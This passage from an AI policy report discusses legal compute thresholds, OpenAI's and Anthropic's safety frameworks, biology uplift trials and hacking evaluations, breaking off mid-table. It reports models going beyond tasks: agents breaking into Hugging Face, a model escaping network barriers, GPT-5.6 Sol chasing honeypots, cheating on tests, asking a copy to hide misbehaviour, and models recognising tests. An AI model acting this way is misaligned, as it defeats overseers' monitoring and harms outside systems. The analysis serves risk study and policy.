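A trigger near the top of the table gives the most time to act but says the least about whether harm will follow. The lower stages combine roughly like this:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success

Suppose ten people a year try to carry out a biological attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. On average, the model would add one successful attack every ten years. A government that waited for attacks might wait a decade for the first and still not know whether AI had made the difference. Testers could look for this increase beforehand by having volunteers attempt harmless versions of the steps in an attack. They could not learn from these tests how many people would attempt a real one, and a helpful model might also increase that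 number.

When no user intends harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, uplift matters less than the model's own tendency to do things nobody has authorized. OpenAI tests for this with "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after such targets in 56 percent of simulated hacking tests run without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

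### Agreeing on the response before the danger

An if-then rule sets out in advance which safeguards are required if a measurement reaches a stated level. Its main appeal is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. For example, a rule might require a developer to have strong safeguards before releasing a model that can help novices make biological weapons. A pessimist who expects such a model next year can accept this rule, and so can a sceptic who expects it in thirty years. The sceptic would object to an immediate ban because it would impose burdens from the first day, but expects the if-then rule to impose almost none for decades.

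The agreement can be shallow, though, because a company that thinks a threshold is far away gives up little by promising to stop there. Keeping the promise requires a large sacrifice only when its models get close, and by then its rivals' models are likely to be close too.

The parties also have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If safeguards become mandatory only once testers have proved that a model is dangerous, the company can release it while the testers are still in doubt, but it has to wait if safeguards become mandatory whenever testers cannot rule the danger out. The weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle differ in the same way about the burden of proof.

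### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 for these duties | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who measures it | The developer | The developer | The developer |
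| What follows | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as in California |
| Who can challenge the result | The developer, before the European Commission and the courts; the Commission itself | The state attorney general, by suing | The state attorney general, by suing |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can use evidence about the model's capabilities to argue that it is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can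 also use such evidence to designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance, largely by capability, and not to release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show that they comply in some other way. The Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

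California's law is more exact about what it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
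- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The definition refers to a foreseeable risk, so the law applies before anyone has been hurt. The definition also excludes help that consists of information people can already find elsewhere. This exclusion is a simple test of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what existing technology makes possible.

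SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it lets them choose those thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Nobody can use the law to challenge a company's thresholds in court as too high.

The bill New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed that ban, leaving only process requirements, and brought the law close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

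### Why legislators count operations

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula. The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

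Compute is a poor proxy for danger, mainly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Suppose a dangerous capability first requires 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After two years it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. After three it takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴, so a model just as dangerous as the first would fall below both thresholds. Developers can also gain capability with less training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer before it replies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than older methods needed. The thresholds can also catch a very large model that has no dangerous skills.

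Defenders of compute thresholds reply that developers know how much compute a model will use before training begins, because they choose its size and the amount of data in advance. A regulator can therefore hear about a model before it exists, whereas nobody can test its capabilities until it is built. Compute is also harder to dispute than a test score, because the use of chips and electricity leaves records.

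The strength of the reply depends on what the threshold triggers. Suppose that testing a harmless model does one hundredth as much harm as leaving a dangerous one untested. A regulator should then require tests whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent, by the same reasoning that explains why civil and criminal courts need different levels of proof. If banning a harmless model does half as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, a ban is justified only when the chance of danger is at least 33 percent. Knowing that a model took 10²⁶ operations to train may well be enough to require tests, but it is hardly enough to justify a ban.

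Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise governments to plan to replace the metric as well as update the number. The EU and California both provide for this to some extent. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and a California agency must send the legislature recommended changes every year from 2027.

### What OpenAI's thresholds require

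Developers' own frameworks use triggers that are closer to the harm itself. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than California's law requires for a catastrophe.

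These criteria closely match the case for acting early on one-off harms. OpenAI accepts that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. But the criteria exclude most of the gradual harms disputed in the social media debate, so a chatbot that slowly made millions of teenagers lonelier would not trigger anything in the framework.

Three capabilities qualify at present: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two levels. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. For hacking, the levels work as follows:

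| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

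OpenAI measures its models' capabilities itself. Its staff run automated tests and bring in experts when they want more evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Employees can report violations, and outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

### From High to Critical in seven months

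OpenAI's models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having a "High" level of hacking capability. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people used it, and giving verified security professionals wider access.

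The release led to a dispute about what the framework required. For models at the High level, the framework also calls for safeguards against the model misbehaving if OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already hedged its summary of this requirement with "probably". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so had broken California's law. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that it had complied. The dispute shows why an if-then rule needs precise wording, especially once a state can fine a company for breaking it.

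In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, reporting that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer behind it. Astra had also taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release and described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests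 for forbidden help, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. That left OpenAI's other filters to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule is debatable. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to revise it before any model got that far. When the time came, OpenAI suspended some work on Astra and continued the rest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), written eleven days after the first warning, still described the revision as future work. OpenAI can answer that its new security requirements were the missing standard. But a halt is much weaker than it sounds if the company can end it by writing its own standard. The original version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*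 had a different test, allowing further development only if a model's risk was "high" or below after safeguards.

The rule did have real consequences. OpenAI said the stricter controls had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Yet OpenAI's broadest stoppages followed things its models had done, rather than what tests showed they could do:

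| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new controls |
| 1 September | OpenAI named Astra Critical | Released it two days later with restricted hacking abilities |
| 20 September | A model in training got past its network barriers | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
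| 5 November | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical | Released it to a small group of vetted customers |

The length of the September stoppage comes from ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's account of the incident. These incidents were precursor events, so OpenAI was still acting before any catastrophe. But capability tests alone would not have revealed the reasons for OpenAI's two longest pauses.

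By November, a model could be rated Critical and still be a planned product, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes. GPT-6 Cyber is designed to find flaws so that defenders can fix them, and OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious ones in the Firefox browser. This is a sensible use of a dangerous capability if the customers are trustworthy. But a Critical rating now triggers limits on who gets a model, instead of the "halt" listed in the framework's table.

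OpenAI has added other checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

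The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing so much about Astra, including facts against the company's own interest. It objects that OpenAI itself defined "Critical", built the scale and did the assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how Astra compares with another company's model. The Institute wants a public registry of the systems that have crossed such thresholds and the evidence for each decision.

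### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was the best-known if-then commitment in the industry. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

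Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious because a pause by one company may do little to reduce the total risk. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause that lapses when rivals are close does not bind a company when it is most tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with tighter conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

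California's law was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it does not prevent such changes or let the state reverse them. It requires a large developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, so the public can see when a trigger has changed.

Anthropic replaced part of the old policy with dated goals. One was to build an internal system that could defeat Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to try, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal by January 2027, and reported success in October 2026. Goals like this can produce useful work, but a company can still release a model before meeting them. The roadmap also promises a policy on the pace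 of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down anyway, nine months after it withdrew a rule requiring it to pause. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security problem had caused the training delay. The pause is evidence that a company can be cautious without a trigger, but it gives outsiders no way to predict when the caution will end.

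Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then promise, but its condition is the company's belief, which nobody else can measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

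### Thresholds for every developer

If companies abandon their triggers because of competition, a trigger that binds all of them should last longer. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put independent evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of development. He still thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

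OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it wants leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI says this would stop companies from falling behind commercially because they are careful. Anthropic gave that problem as its reason for dropping its pledge.

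OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity sits between compute and capability on the chain. It would reflect gains from a more efficient training method, which an operation count misses, but it would not distinguish a model that is good at chemistry from one that is good at poetry. Developers would also have to measure it on the same text, since the figure depends on the text used, and someone would have to make sure that none of them had trained on that text.

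## How well capability measurements predict harm

A town can trust a river gauge because people have compared its readings with past floods. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so it is unclear whether an AI model's high score on a biology test predicts harm or is only a substitute that researchers use because they cannot measure the harm itself.

A capability measurement predicts harm if higher scores go with a higher chance of harm. It fails to do so when models score well but give people little practical help, or when hardly anyone wants to use that help for an attack.

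### A trial in a biology laboratory

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest AI models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help. Such results influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards, but they do not show that a beginner could put a model's answers into practice.

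Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, with no teacher and no written procedures. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Together, these tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

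Four people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

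The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

### Why both camps can cite the trial

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports no significant advantage for novices with AI models, but a positive trend. People who think AI adds little to biological risk can cite the lack of a significant advantage, and the fact that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who are worried can point out that those with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models date from mid-2025,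 so the result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a model released since.

Much of the argument is about why the participants failed. If they lacked "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes from practice, a better chatbot might not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice. Sixty participants with models requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29.

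Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. The 41 percent figure may be too high for participants in general, though, because those who spotted bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. About 55 percent of participants working without AI models learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But far fewer participants assembled the DNA or produced the virus than the researchers had expected.

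### From laboratory success to an outbreak

No experiment can show how much a better laboratory result would raise the risk of an attack, but forecasters can estimate it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of participants with AI models to complete the core tasks, while the median virologist expected 40 percent.

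Forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's result. It would rise to 0.7 percent if a new trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. By these estimates, laboratory uplift is a valid indicator of risk, but risk rises much more slowly than the trial score. The forecasters had badly overestimated the trial's result, so their estimates are a weak substitute for data.

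### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on Hong's trial and calls the laboratory evidence mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a more worrying finding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. But they would still have to carry it out. Of the 29 people in Hong's trial who had models and used the right pieces and method to assemble DNA, 17 still failed.

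AI's help is much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Only 57 people took part, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Models can evidently help novices a lot on computer-based tasks but much less in the laboratory.

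Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of Hong's co-authors says their trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. He proposes trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests can still be trusted. He notes that this works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.

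METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a faster method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a computer program, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small and covered AI research rather than biology, but similar trials of computer-based work could keep up with new model releases. Trials that involve growing cells would still take weeks.

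### Hacking scores and the break-in that followed

Hacking offers a better chance to compare scores with real events, because models can carry out attacks themselves. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built to be attacked. In one range, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This average is a useful early sign because it can show progress before any model completes the attack.

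By mid-May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the first attack is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about 37 percent of the time. Success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely.

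Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The scores of OpenAI's own models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent by the previous November. Test scores therefore gave two to eight months' warning that models could carry out a real attack, depending on which score counts as the warning. But nobody had said beforehand which score would mean such an attack was near, and it is easy to pick one afterwards.

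The scores showed what models could do when told to attack, but the break-in happened because agents went beyond their task. AISI's ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

One incident cannot show that capability scores predict harm. Researchers would need to know how often high-scoring and low-scoring models lead to attacks. The same capabilities also help defenders find and repair flaws, so if defenders benefit more than attackers do, successful attacks could become rarer for a time even as scores rise.

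### Scores that miss what a model can do

Testers can underestimate a model if they fail to get its best performance, which researchers call weak elicitation. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In Hong's trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. In AISI's tests, scores were still rising at the largest computing budget tried, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

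Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, asked models to choose the next experiment in 20 real research projects. The best model met about 41 percent of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that models had relevant knowledge they had not used. A biologist might give such a hint without thinking, while a novice would not know what to ask. Testers therefore need to report both the most a skilled user can get from a model and what the people they are worried about would get.

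Tests also become too easy. If two models both score close to 100 percent, the test cannot show that one is more dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology questions no longer provide useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI's hacking tests had also become too easy for the newest models by May, and that the models' sudden improvement made forecasts unreliable.

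An easy test is useful as long as models fail it, because failure suggests they can't do harder work either. Passing removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Hong's trial shows how large the gap can be between passing a test and helping a novice.

### Models that recognize a test

AI models can recognize signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave differently, as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so a test may reveal little about how they usually behave. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and observed it reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

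METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misbehaviour. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol often went after OpenAI's honeypots and GPT-6 Astra never did, but Astra may only have been better at recognizing them.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic, examine the model's written reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. These checks do not help if the model hides its reasoning or behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring. Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for uplift trials, in which people carry out the tasks, although a model could still give them worse advice if it recognized the study.

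### Developers and their examiners

Developers run many of the tests themselves and decide what to publish. Outside testers often depend on developers for access. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

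AI developers also help fund this research. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Hong's trial was partly funded by industry through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The researchers in that trial registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. A funder would have found it hard to influence the result without breaching these safeguards.

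### Three scores for one model

METR summarizes a model's ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three very different estimates because the model often cheated, for example by finding a task's hidden answers.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
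| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured capability. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats six times and fails twice. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if testers discard the cheating attempts (two out of four), and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The task is then above, at or below the model's 50 percent time horizon, respectively.

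The estimates are also uncertain because METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, so a figure of 270 hours is far longer than any task METR tested. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of its longest tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

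METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical level for speeding up AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI supplied. A rule that applied at 24 hours would have covered the model under two of the scoring methods but not under METR's usual one.

The best way to score a model that cheats on a test depends on the harm in question. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But a model that breaks into the part of a system that holds the answers has shown a skill useful for hacking, so it should not score zero on a test of hacking risk.

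### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A capability test score describes only the model, so it doesn't measure marginal risk, which is the difference the model makes to what people could already do. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests, quotes a definition of uplift studies as measuring performance "relative to a status quo", but people disagree about which status quo to use.

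Evaluators who compare each model only with the one before it may never find a large increase. If every new model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after eight releases the novice is 4.3 times as likely to succeed (1.2⁸). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's framework, would reveal that growth. But evaluators could then penalize a new model for help that anyone can already get from a free one, in which case withholding the new model would protect nobody.

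The right baseline depends on the decision. A company considering one release should compare its model with everything else available that day. A legislature writing rules for all developers should compare models with what was available on a fixed date, because its rules could affect the whole series of models. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 suits the company's decision, and Hong's comparison with the internet is closer to what the legislature needs.

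An internet-only comparison group is becoming artificial, because ordinary internet use increasingly includes AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI tools occasionally. It is similarly getting harder to find teenagers who live ordinary lives but have never used social media.

### How the errors compare with those in social media research

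Capability tests avoid some of the worst problems of social media research because researchers can repeat them exactly and don't have to rely on people's memories, but the two kinds of research have other problems in common.

| Problem | Social media research | Capability measurement | Can better testing repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor basic measure | Teenagers misjudge their screen time | Testers miss part of a model's ability | Largely, with more computing power and skilled users |
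| Limited range | An average hides the most vulnerable users | Top models all pass the easy tasks | Yes, with harder tasks, though they also go out of date |
| Results depend on the analysis | Adjusting for background shrinks the association from −0.068 to −0.005 | A time horizon of 11, 71 or over 270 hours | Yes, by choosing the rule in advance and reporting the alternatives |
| Subjects know about the study | People who quit may expect to feel better | Models may recognize a test | Only partly |
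| The product changes | Feeds change during a trial | New models arrive before a trial ends | Partly, with quicker trials |
| Companies control the evidence | Platforms withhold data | Developers test themselves and may approve outside reports | No, outsiders need access that a company cannot refuse |
| Uncertain link to harm | Researchers observe the harm but dispute its cause | Researchers observe the ability but dispute the harm it will lead to | Only as far as uplift |

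Social media researchers can see that many teenagers are depressed and have to work out whether Instagram is responsible. AI researchers start with a possible cause of harm, such as a model that answers virology questions well, and have to work out whether anyone will be hurt. Larger laboratory trials with current models would measure how much the answers help a beginner, but not how many people want to start an outbreak.

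## Rules that produce evidence

Companies' records contain some of the evidence that capability tests cannot supply, such as how often users ask for dangerous help and how often safeguards fail. Other evidence does not exist because nobody has had to collect it. Since 2024, researchers have debated whether legislatures should pass rules to obtain such evidence while proof of harm is still weak.

### The call for evidence-based AI policy

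In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving advanced AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal". A ban on releasing a model would presumably qualify and a duty to register it would not, but many rules fall in between.

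In their 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also suggested a registry of capable models, but left open who would have to report what, and to whom. Transformer observed at the time that many people calling for evidence-based policy opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. This implied that they wanted lawmakers to leave such risks alone until more was known, which is only partly true of the 2024 call.

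### Why weak evidence can favour a rule

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more evidence of the same kind will not correct the bias. One bias comes from what companies disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

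Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms. Researchers' interests also matter. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they emphasized performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Leaks and news reports favour alarming findings, so not all biases hide harm, but the argument only requires that time alone will not remove the biases.

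Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They draw the opposite conclusion about process regulation, because such rules usually cost less and can supply the missing knowledge.

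An invented example shows why uncertainty can favour a reporting rule. Suppose that restricting a harmful product prevents a loss of 100, while restricting a harmless one forfeits benefits of 50. A reporting rule would reveal which kind of product it is. The worth of the report is a kind of option value, the gain from choosing after learning:

| Chance that the product is harmful | Best result without the report | Result with the report | Worth of the report |
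|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (no restriction) | 1 | 1 |
| One in three | 0 (either choice) | 33 | 33 |
| 95% | 92.5 (restriction) | 95 | 2.5 |

If the reporting costs 5, it is worthwhile only in the middle row, where the findings could easily change the decision. A legislature that is already almost certain of harm gains little from another report and should restrict the product.

### The 15 goals

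Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, none of which depends on a particular theory of AI risk. They fall into five groups:

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | National AI institutes that study risks and test systems |
| Show what developers are building | Registration of advanced models; basic facts and intended uses; records of computing power |
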